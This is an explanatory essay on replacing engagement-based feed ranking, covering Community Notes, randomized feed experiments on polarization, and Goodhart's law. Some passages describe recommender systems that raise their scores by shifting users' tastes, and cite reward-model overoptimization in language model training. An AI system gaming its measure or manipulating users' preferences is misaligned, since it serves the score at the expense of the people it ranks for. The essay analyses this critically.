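Giving people a consideration they can weigh is close to what Klenk means by revealing reasons, and it seems to matter to readers. Laprevotte cites research in which people trusted notes more than warnings without explanations, largely because notes explain what is wrong. Keith Coleman, who helped create the system, recalls in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that people in early tests said they generally liked the person posting but appreciated learning that the claim might be inaccurate.

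Notes also come closer to passing the correction test than any feed discussed so far. When the bus company drops its plan, a passenger could add a note to the old notice saying that the stop is staying, with a link to the announcement. Other people would check the note, and if it passed, every later reader would see it, not only the cyclist.

In practice, a notice that matters to 300 passengers might never reach enough contributors to pass. The two-week lock is also a problem under the counterfactual test, because if the company revived its plan a month later, the note would be wrong and further ratings could no longer change its status. Users on Meta's platforms also cannot appeal a note they think is mistaken.

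The larger limitation is that a note helps people decide what to believe about a post the feed has already shown them. Meta doesn't demote a post for having a note, although it did demote posts that its fact-checkers had rated false. The insult to cyclists is an opinion, so there may be nothing in it to correct, and engagement ranking would still put it first. The recall notice for the cracked fork is accurate and needs no note, but the cyclist still won't see it unless the ranking changes.

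## Measuring what a replacement does to people

Outsiders can check Community Notes because X publishes the data. Platforms run most experiments on their feeds in private, and the survey-model trials at Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou mostly counted ratings, complaints and visits. Those numbers don't show whether a new ranking changes how people feel about those they disagree with, which is the purpose of bridging. Academic researchers have found ways to measure this without a platform's permission.

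### Changing a feed from the outside

The researchers' main tool is a browser extension, a small program that participants add to their browser. When a participant opens a feed, the platform sends a batch of posts in its usual order. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears, sends it to the researchers' server and displays the version the server returns. The researchers randomly assign participants to see either a re-ranked feed or the platform's order. The extension logs what participants see and do, and participants report how they feel in surveys.

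Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used this method in a larger and longer experiment than any before it. Re-ranking takes time, and a slow feed could annoy people whatever it contained. The control group's posts therefore passed through the same server, which returned every batch after half a second whether or not it had changed anything. For the survey results, Stray and colleagues compared how much each group's answers had changed since the start:

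effect = (change in the treated group) − (change in the control group)

This matters in an election year, when everyone's feelings may be hardening. Suppose people start out rating their own party 40 degrees warmer than the other on a 100-degree scale. By election week the gap has grown to 41 in the control group and shrunk to 39.5 in the treated group. The estimated effect is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 degrees, although the treated group itself moved by only half a degree. (These figures are invented.)

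*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that the method covers only people who install the extension, and can test only changes that can be made from outside the platform's own systems.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition in which researchers submitted ranking algorithms to a panel of expert judges. The organizers then tested three of the entries, along with two algorithms they had chosen themselves. The sample was 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Each person got one of the five algorithms, or no change, on all three platforms. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election.

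| Arm | What the ranker did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
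| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed |

The first two arms used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also paid for part of those arms. The second arm combined them like this:

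score = average of six constructive qualities − ½ × average of three divisive ones − ½ × average of four toxic ones

Suppose the post calling cyclists freeloaders scores 0.1 for constructive qualities, 0.6 for divisive ones and 0.7 for toxic ones. Its total is 0.1 − 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.55. The bus notice might score 0.05 for constructive qualities and zero for the other two, so it would rank above the insult. But a friend's warm caption on some photos would rank well above the notice, which contains little compassion or curiosity.

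The re-ranking lasted less than the full six months for most people. The two Jigsaw arms started in early September. The other arms started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. By the last survey, in January, participants had used the altered feeds for three to four months.

### A small fall in polarization

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The researchers measured it by asking people to rate each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and to say how comfortable they were having friends from each party. They had committed in advance to combining all five arms for the main result.

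The combined index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05), which is tiny for any one person. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person would be less polarized than a randomly chosen control about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of roughly 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the reduction equals around two and a half years of that rise.

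The evidence is weaker than the headline result implies. The thermometer result by itself misses the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.1). Treated people grew slightly warmer toward the other side and slightly cooler toward their own, by similar amounts, so about half of the narrowing came from people liking their own side less. Neither change was significant on its own. Among people who hadn't used X before the trial, the fall was 0.015 and not significant.

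In the results for each arm, the first two columns are in standard deviations, and asterisks mark p < 0.05. "Experience" is an index of good and bad experiences on the platforms.

| Arm | Polarization | Experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
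| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Two arms individually produced statistically significant reductions in polarization. The differences between arms are small next to the uncertainty in each, so these results don't show that those two work and the others don't. The estimates are all in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging.

The researchers found no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The team's preregistered plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed ten primary outcomes, and with that many tests, some could appear significant by chance. A strict correction would require p < 0.005, which the fall in experience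 would meet (p of about 0.002) but the fall in polarization would not (p of about 0.02).

### The arm closest to cross-group approval

Diverse Approval, the arm most relevant to bridging-based ranking, had no significant effect on polarization. The estimate was −0.011, with a 95% range of roughly −0.046 to +0.024, so the true effect could be zero or as large as that of Add News.

The arm also didn't test cross-group approval as Polis or Community Notes practise it, because no Republicans or Democrats voted on the posts. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, read each post and guessed on a scale of 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower guess decided its priority, which is the rule Remesh uses with real votes. The team didn't systematically check the guesses against what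 actual partisans thought. If the guesses were poor, we can learn little about real approval from the trial.

The posts came from a shared pool of news outlets, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress, and the ranker didn't tailor them to the user. From mid-November it also filtered out posts about state and city issues. A notice about the cyclist's bus stop could never have entered that pool. If the platform had already put the notice in the cyclist's feed and the ranker had classed it as a post about a social issue, the ranker would have replaced it with something of national interest.

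### What happened to time spent

Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only a few minutes a day on each site in the browser, so these are changes of about 7%, 11% and 11%. The team says it doesn't know why X differs.

These combined figures probably don't describe all five arms. They are nearly identical to the supplement's figures for the two Jigsaw arms, while a simple average of the five arms gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes. The likely cause is the statistical model for daily use, which compares people only if they are at the same stage of the trial on the same date. The other three arms started a month after the assumed start date for most of the control group, so they would have contributed very little to the combined figures.

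On X, Diverse Approval instead cut active time by about half a minute a day, or 17%. That drop would matter to a platform choosing a ranker for business reasons. But the title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is defensible, because total time across the three platforms didn't change detectably in the two arms that reduced polarization significantly.

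Time in the browser is also an imperfect measure of time on the platform. Someone who disliked the altered feed could have switched to a phone, where the extension couldn't run, and the logs would show a drop in use.

### Hiding hostility for a week

Stray and colleagues built on an earlier experiment on X. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American partisans in the summer before the 2024 US election and tested both increasing and decreasing their exposure to hostile political posts. A language model scored political posts on the same eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used in prepared feeds, and a post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

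In one experiment, the extension moved each of these posts down by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with a score of 5 would drop 150 places. Half the participants saw fewer than 94 posts a day, so in practice it disappeared from view. In the other experiment, the extension added hostile posts from the feeds of other participants on the same political side. Both experiments left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week.

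People who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% range 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). In short questions inside the feed, people also reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 when they saw less hostility, and about 5 points more when they saw more. The effects on emotion had faded by the final survey, but the effects on warmth had not. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because the effect reversed when the treatment did.

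Piccardi's team measured warmth toward the other party, whereas Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. Stray and colleagues describe the two results as similar, but part of their change came from people cooling toward their own party. Piccardi's participants also had more exposure to the intervention. The researchers had screened them for political feeds and reminded them to use X in the browser every day, and half kept the feed open for more than 19 minutes a day.

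Accounts differ on how the change affected engagement. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time, sessions, likes or reposts. *Science* published a later version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, that version found that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes the drop as slight. The effect is probably small, since it appears in one analysis but not the other.

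These findings can look inconsistent with Meta's experiments around the 2020 election, in which chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources each left polarization unchanged. To reconcile them, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity itself has a measurable effect. This explanation only partly fits the Challenge's results, because Add News did as well as any other arm without removing anything.

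### Building the feed instead of intercepting it

William Brady and colleagues tested feeds without an extension by using Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed. They gave each of 2,000 partisan users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), one feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", moved down posts from people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

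Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that after the election, the engagement feed showed 57.3% more political posts than the newest-first feed. Its users also came to see more dislike of the other party among people in their network than other participants did. Critics of engagement ranking would expect both results. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

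Brady presents the diversified feed as a matter of fair representation, with no "top-down decision about content itself". That is hard to reconcile with the university's description of the feed as designed to lower the chance of toxic posts. Some of the fall in toxicity must come from that design, so the experiment doesn't show that limiting the reach of the loudest accounts would be enough.

According to reading notes on *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the team's paper in *Nature*, the diversified feed also had no significant effect on animosity between the parties. People's likes, posts and shares hardly changed under any of the feeds.

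### When relations improve and the feed gets worse

The Bluesky users enjoyed the new feed more, but their animosity did not clearly change. Participants in the Challenge became slightly less polarized, but their experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Advocates of new rankings tend to hope that experience and polarization will improve together, but these trials give little support for that.

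The experience index measures whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, people had felt a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the drop. Stray and colleagues suggest this may be because news is often upsetting and posts that contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant. Some rankers may also have removed posts people valued and added posts from accounts they had never followed. The researchers add in their summary that nobody had really tested the rankers on users beforehand, so some of the loss might be avoidable.

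These explanations call for different responses. If Challenging Stereotypes removed a friend's post about a council meeting to make room for a senator's, the user lost something they had reason to see, and a fall in the index would correctly reflect that loss. If Add News showed someone an accurate report of a flood, the index might also fall, even though the ranking had served them well. Similarly, the recall notice for the cyclist's cracked fork could upset them and still be very useful. A drop in reported experience is a reason to investigate, but a platform would need the answers to the separate questions to know what had gone wrong.

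The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic arm provides the best evidence that a ranking can avoid the conflict. It reduced polarization about as much as Add News, and its effect on experience was small and not significant. It reordered the posts already in people's feeds without adding posts from strangers. However, one arm's result is weak support for a general rule, and the differences between arms could not be reliably distinguished in this trial.

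If a change makes a user's feed duller or more upsetting but politics slightly less hostile, the user alone has to put up with the worse feed, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Someone has to decide how much a user should accept for the sake of everyone else. The change would be easier to justify if users knew about it and had some say in it.

### Why warmth isn't evidence of reasons

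Suppose the cyclist feels two degrees warmer toward drivers at the end of a trial. The cyclist may have read a driver's fair account of how a new road layout would affect deliveries. The ranker may have hidden the posts about freeloaders, which had given a false picture of what most drivers think. Or a feed full of cats may have distracted the cyclist from thinking about roads. The thermometer reading would be the same in each case, but only the driver's account gave the cyclist a reason to think differently. Hiding the insults was still worth something, because it removed a misleading influence.

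Piccardi and colleagues' main treatment removed posts, so its effect isn't evidence that anyone learned anything in favour of the other side. Coldness towards the other side is also sometimes warranted. People whose opponents really are threatening them would be wrong to feel warmer towards those opponents because a feed had stopped mentioning the threat.

Better evidence would come from measuring whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Stray and colleagues asked the questions needed to do this. Participants estimated how an average member of the other party would answer questions about political violence, and also gave their own views. Comparing each party's estimates with the other party's actual answers would show whether a feed had corrected a misperception. The published results report effects on the estimates and on people's own views separately, but don't compare the two. In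 Challenging Stereotypes, the arm designed to correct such misperceptions, people's estimates of the other side's support for violence rose slightly, though not significantly at the usual threshold.

Brady and colleagues measured how accurately people judged what their network found acceptable. People's judgments were more accurate with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed. Oddly, people on the engagement feed underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts, according to Kellogg Insight. Brady suspects that seeing so many fights made them assume that everyone disapproved.

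Researchers could also measure knowledge, but the Challenge's test of it was narrow. Participants saw five recent political headlines, some of them altered, and said which were true. Add News didn't improve their scores. People see top headlines in many places, and recognizing one doesn't show that they understand why anyone disagrees about it. A researcher could instead ask people to write the best case for a policy they oppose, then ask the policy's supporters whether it reflects their own reasons.

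The counterfactual test suggests a more direct experiment. One group would see conciliatory posts that are true, such as a report that most drivers support a safer junction. Another would see posts that are equally friendly and well written but out of date, because drivers have since changed their minds. Researchers would correct the outdated claims in a debriefing afterwards. If participants could check the claims, an equal rise in warmth in both groups would mean that the friendly tone caused it, while a larger rise in the first group would mean that the facts contributed too. None of these trials made this comparison.

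### Who and what the trials left out

The Challenge's participants are an unusual group. Recruiters screened more than 250,000 people, of whom about 17,000 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, though the registered plan had allowed for up to 12,000. People dropped out at similar rates in every arm, so the comparison between arms is probably fair. But the results come from people willing to keep an unfamiliar extension in their browser for months in return for about $10. At least 30% of their social media use also had to be on a computer, whereas most people mainly use their phones.

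Stray and colleagues argue that these limits make their estimates too low. A platform could also change the feed on phones. People who feel less hostile would also share less hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. That benefit can't build up when participants are scattered across three huge networks. The argument about phones is strong for people who mostly use social media on their phones. The argument about sharing is plausible, but Brady and colleagues found no significant change in what their participants shared over eight weeks.

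The largest omission in these trials is how a new ranking would affect what people write. A browser extension changes what a few thousand readers see, which is too few to noticeably change any politician's or journalist's audience, so the posts in these trials were still written for the old ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that writers would become more constructive if a whole platform rewarded it. Writers might also learn which phrases a classifier scores as compassionate, and this kind of experiment can't show which would happen.

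Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system for Bluesky and related apps that will offer feeds like these to anyone who wants one. If enough people choose them, people who write posts will have a reason to respond. But people who pick a calmer feed probably differ from those who don't, so measuring its effects will require assigning some users to it at random, as Brady and colleagues did.

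## What happens when the new measures are pushed hard

A platform that permanently ranked posts by survey answers or cross-group approval would push those measures much harder than any trial has. Whenever someone opened the app, its ranker would search thousands of posts for the highest scores, and creators would learn what scores well. Optimization pressure is how hard a ranker, its makers, creators or raters push a measure upward.

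The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In practice, the damage ranges from slight to severe, depending on why the measure diverges from the goal. The law would rule out every replacement for engagement only if taken literally.

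### Four forms of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms, which often occur together.

The simplest problem is selection on error. Every score is part value and part error, so the highest-scoring posts usually got there partly by luck and are worth less than they seem. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid this.

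Extreme cases cause a different problem, because a relationship that holds for ordinary posts may fail for unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A survey model learns from people's answers about posts that the old ranking showed them, but it may give its highest scores to a kind of post that hardly anyone has rated.

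A measure can also correlate with value only because a third factor causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language model training, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but a system that rewards length may get longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, careful writers link to reputable sources, but a careless writer can add such links without taking any more care.

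The last form is deliberate gaming by people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

### What selection costs

Selection on error is easy to calculate if value and error both follow bell curves. Put the measure and the real value on standard scales, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and let r be the correlation between them. Then:

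expected value = r × score

If r is 0.5, an item scoring 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If r is 0.7, its expected value is 2.1, which is still 30% below its score. About one in 24 items scoring 3 is worse than average when r is 0.5, compared with about one in 600 when r is 0.7.

Scores above 3 are normal at the top of a feed. About one item in 740 scores that high, so a pool of a few thousand candidates would usually contain several.

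In this model a higher score always means a higher expected value, so it is still right to sort by the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because a designer who knows how noisy a measure is can correct for it. The correction matters when a measure is noisier for some posts than for others. If r is 0.5 for political posts and 0.7 for posts about cats, a political post scoring 3 has an expected value of 1.5, while a cat post scoring 2.5 has an expected value of 1.75, so sorting by raw score would put them in the wrong order.

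The bell-curve model stops working when a few errors are enormous. Suppose r is 0.7, but a trick gives one post in 1,000 a score of 5, although that post is worth no more than average. The table shows the average value of the posts that pass each cut-off.

| Posts scoring above | Average value without the trick | Average value with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

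Once some posts use the trick, selecting more strictly makes the feed worse, and nearly every post scoring above 4 uses it. But the correlation across all posts falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, so an engineer who checked the measure on a random sample would see almost nothing wrong.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this. When errors follow a bell curve, the measure becomes less informative among the top items, but only very slowly. When value has an upper limit and very large errors are common enough, selecting harder eventually lowers the value of what is selected, until it is no better than a random choice. For such cases, their rough rule for safe selection allows choosing the top 14% when the correlation between measure and value is 0.99, and requires a correlation of 0.99995 to choose the top 1%. The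 rule applies to measures with small errors, so it gives no useful figure for a correlation of 0.7. But a feed that shows 35 posts out of a few thousand chooses roughly the top 1%, and no survey model has a correlation close to 0.99995.

Most of these proofs assume that errors are unrelated to value. That assumption fits feeds poorly, because people with worthless posts have the most to gain from gaming the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes the assumption.

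### When the ranking changes people's tastes

A ranker can also raise its score by changing what people like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people with those tastes react more predictably. A system that maximizes engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move users towards those tastes, even if no engineer intended it.

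They propose predicting such shifts before launch. A model learns from past users' choices how tastes change in response to what people see, and then simulates how they would change under a new ranker. To judge the result, the designers compare it with changes they have less reason to worry about. One comparison is with the user's starting tastes, and the other is with the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalized version of the ranker maximizes the sum of three quantities:

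objective = value by current tastes + value by starting tastes + value by tastes after random recommendations

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The short-sighted system in the table maximizes the immediate reaction, and the long-term systems maximize the total over ten recommendations.

| System | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
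|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term system got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' starting tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalized long-term system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company would notice it. They also designed the simulated users so that changing their tastes would increase engagement. They show that the incentive to change tastes can matter, and say that nobody had yet measured how often real platforms cause harmful shifts.

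Asking users doesn't remove this incentive, because their answers reflect tastes that the recommender may already have changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that asks a user after each item whether they want more or less of some quality, while each item also shifts the user's stated taste towards itself. They scored 100,000 versions of the recommender with a test that underestimated this shift. The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction, but the version with the highest test score achieved a real satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available version. This toy model has only one user and one quality, and shows only that a good correlation before launch doesn't guarantee a good result afterwards.

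Experiments with real people have found a smaller effect of the same kind. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which people saw a system's predicted rating before trying an item. People rated the item higher if researchers had secretly raised the prediction, and lower if researchers had lowered it. Feeds rarely display predicted ratings, so their surveys may be less affected. Still, reminding users in a survey that the platform picked a video specially for them could inflate their answers.

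Judging a feed by the tastes people had at the start doesn't work in general, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he did. His first exposure counts as −100 and each later one as +100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they happen has a positive total by the third. Judging by Bob's starting tastes would protect him, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories forever.

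Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences change. Each one either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. The researchers remain hopeful because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

They also notice that the same numbers can fit a different story, in which the influence in Bob's case looks welcome. If the cyclist had no interest in council meetings until a few posts explained how the council decides on bus routes, their tastes might follow the same path as Bob's. But the posts gave the cyclist reasons to care, which a record of preferences over time doesn't include. This is a strong argument against relying on preferences alone, however carefully a platform measures them.

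Preventing all change would also be a mistake. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn what they value by trying things. Varied experience lets them find out, while a narrow range of similar items can sustain a mistaken belief about what they value. Some users may deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their tastes from drifting, a behavior Mollabagher (2025) models in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*. A ranker that treated every skipped post as a dislike would get these users' preferences wrong.

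### Creators who write for the score

Creators respond to whatever a platform rewards, and this can be good. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation* (2026) reports that users were significantly more likely to retract misleading posts after the posts received a public community note. Supporters of bridging hope writers will change in similar ways before they post.

A change can raise a score by giving readers more reason to look at the post, or by affecting only the measure. The table gives invented examples of both.

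| What the platform rewards | A change that helps readers | A change that mainly helps the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Worth your time" answers | Getting to the point sooner | Ending by telling viewers how much they have learned |
| Approval from both parties | Stating the other side's case fairly | Attacking a third group that both parties dislike |
| Posts that a model labels compassionate | Telling people how to help | Adding kind words to the same old insult |

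Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and bases part of the grade on the number of questions. Students then ask questions that waste everyone's time. Creators may distort a measure in a similar way without bad intent, by copying whatever did well last week.

A measure can also lead people to stop making things it leaves out. Manheim gives the example of a school whose results depend half on reading and half on arithmetic, so science and art don't affect them. Similarly, a feed that rewarded only survey answers and cross-party approval would give a bus company little reason to keep posting notices, since too few people would rate them.

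AI increases this pressure. A creator can have a language model write fifty versions of a post, score them with an imitation of the platform's model, and publish the highest-scoring one. This is much easier than learning to write fairly about the other side, and it adds a round of selection that partly favors posts the model overrates, before the platform's own ranker has seen them.

Nobody knows yet whether the changes in the middle column or the right-hand column would dominate, since the feed experiments couldn't measure how creators adapt. That probably depends on which changes are easier for creators to make, so a platform should prefer measures that are hard to raise without improving the post.

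### Biased and coordinated raters

Community Notes provides the best evidence on raters. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, early contributors tended to call notes from their own side helpful and posts from the other side misleading. Bridging was meant to fix this, but bias can still affect the results.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the public algorithm on simulated notes whose real helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm left only about 1% of the helpful notes unpublished. With a realistic number of ratings, it left more than 40% unpublished under most assumptions, even though every rater was honest. When the researchers added raters who set out to block helpful notes, a minority of 5% to 20% was enough to suppress the notes it targeted. The share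 needed depended on how polarized the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

These results come from simulated raters, and X has safeguards beyond the core algorithm. On a platform with 1.5 million raters, even 5% would be 75,000 people. But raters can block a note without conspiring, as the election rumour in Los Angeles showed. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that about fifty notes were submitted to correct it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) say in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that earlier work had shown that the algorithm was good at picking helpful notes, but that little was known about how ratings change once a note is visible.

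*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford researchers and X's team, found that coordinated raters could also create apparent consensus for some weak notes. X has deployed mitigations.

Some defences against bad raters create new problems. Since September 2022, X has tied contributors' eligibility to how often they agree with the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice consensus-based auditing. It removes careless raters, but it also rewards contributors for agreeing with the majority. A contributor who has good evidence against a popular note risks their eligibility by voting against it, and may instead guess how others will vote. X also holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarized, according to R Street Institute. This stops partisan notes, but it would also stop an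 accurate correction that one party didn't want to hear.

### Defences and their costs

The most obvious defence is to use several measures together. If two measures each have a correlation of 0.5 with value and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of 0.63. With scores and value both in standard deviations from the mean, an item scoring 3 on the average has an expected value of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for an item scoring 3 on one measure alone. Averaging doesn't help if both measures have the same errors. Manheim makes this point about schools, where adding tests in more subjects doesn't help if students are cheating on tests. Survey answers and cross-group approval share some errors, since a false story that everyone enjoys can score well on both. Checking the story against a source would help more than adding a third measure of approval.

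Platforms could also keep some surveys out of training and use them only for auditing. Meta judged its survey model partly by the same question it had trained the model to predict. It would be better to ask a separate sample of users a different question the next day. If answers to the training question kept improving while the audit answers stayed flat, the ranker would probably be raising survey scores without making users more satisfied. The closest idea in Manheim's paper is a secret metric, which people can't game because they don't know what it is. Manheim warns that secrecy wears off as people see what gets rewarded, and that it damages trust. Audit questions have a similar weakness, because a company that launches whichever version does best on the audit is optimizing for the audit too, though more slowly.

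Choosing raters at random makes it harder for members of a group to all rate the same note. X now compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X itself asked for ratings, and holds the note back if the two differ too much. Selvam and colleagues favour this approach partly because the alternatives have worse drawbacks. Requiring more ratings would delay good notes, and stricter identity checks would shut out honest contributors. But random raters often know little about a note's subject, such as whether a particular bus still stops at its usual place.

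Open data lets manipulators study the system, and X's team told Asterisk that because they publish everything, they couldn't simply add up votes. But outside researchers used the same data to find the weaknesses described here, and X fixed at least one of them. Truong and colleagues had to study X's algorithm because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or code. A secret system may have the same flaws, and most of the people looking for them will want to exploit them. Openness therefore seems worth the risk if someone is paid to act on what outsiders find.

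Platforms can revise their survey questions regularly. Manheim recommends scheduled reviews because even a good measure becomes less accurate as people adapt to it, and schools write new tests every year for the same reason. Each revision makes it harder to compare results over time and gives a company another chance to pick the question that is best for retention. Asking the old and new questions side by side for a few months would deal with the first problem, and publishing the results for rejected questions would help with the second.

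### Scoring reasons or setting limits

A platform could safely maximize a measure that tracked people's reasons perfectly, but no such measure exists. An imperfect measure would be good enough if its errors followed a bell curve and nobody adapted to it. Neither condition is likely to last on a large platform, so any measure would probably stop tracking people's reasons if a ranker simply maximized it.

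Manheim suggests limiting maximization by using a measure to set a standard and giving no credit for exceeding it. In the example with the trick posts, a platform could treat every post scoring above 2 as equally good, then choose among them for variety or according to the user's instructions. The posts it showed would have an average value of 1.6, compared with 0.1 if it required scores above 4. The rule weakens the incentive to cheat, since a creator whose post has passed gains nothing by pushing its score higher.

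Reasons can also work as limits. When a ranker adds reasons to a score, a large enough value for something else can outweigh them, so a false post could still rank highly because it is very funny. A limit prevents this. If a passenger reports that the bus stop is staying and someone confirms it, the old notice comes down whatever its predicted score. If the cyclist has said that they wish they could stop watching cat videos but can't, the ranker no longer counts predicted watch time in favour of showing them another.

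Limits have their own problems. Someone has to decide whether a reported reason is true, and a platform that uses a model to check has added another measure that people can learn to fool. People also treat limits as targets. Manheim cites the limit on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule staff as close to the maximum as they could. Similarly, if posts had to score above 2, creators would produce many posts that scored just above 2.

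The larger difficulty is that a limit can only exclude posts. It would remove the outdated bus notice, but it couldn't find the recall notice for the cyclist's cracked fork among thousands of other posts. Finding it takes a score, such as a model's estimate of how much a post affects this user. This is a reason to use scores to find candidates and limits to rule some out, without always showing the highest-scoring post. A company that did this would lose some measured performance, and the loss would show up in its launch experiments long before any benefit did.
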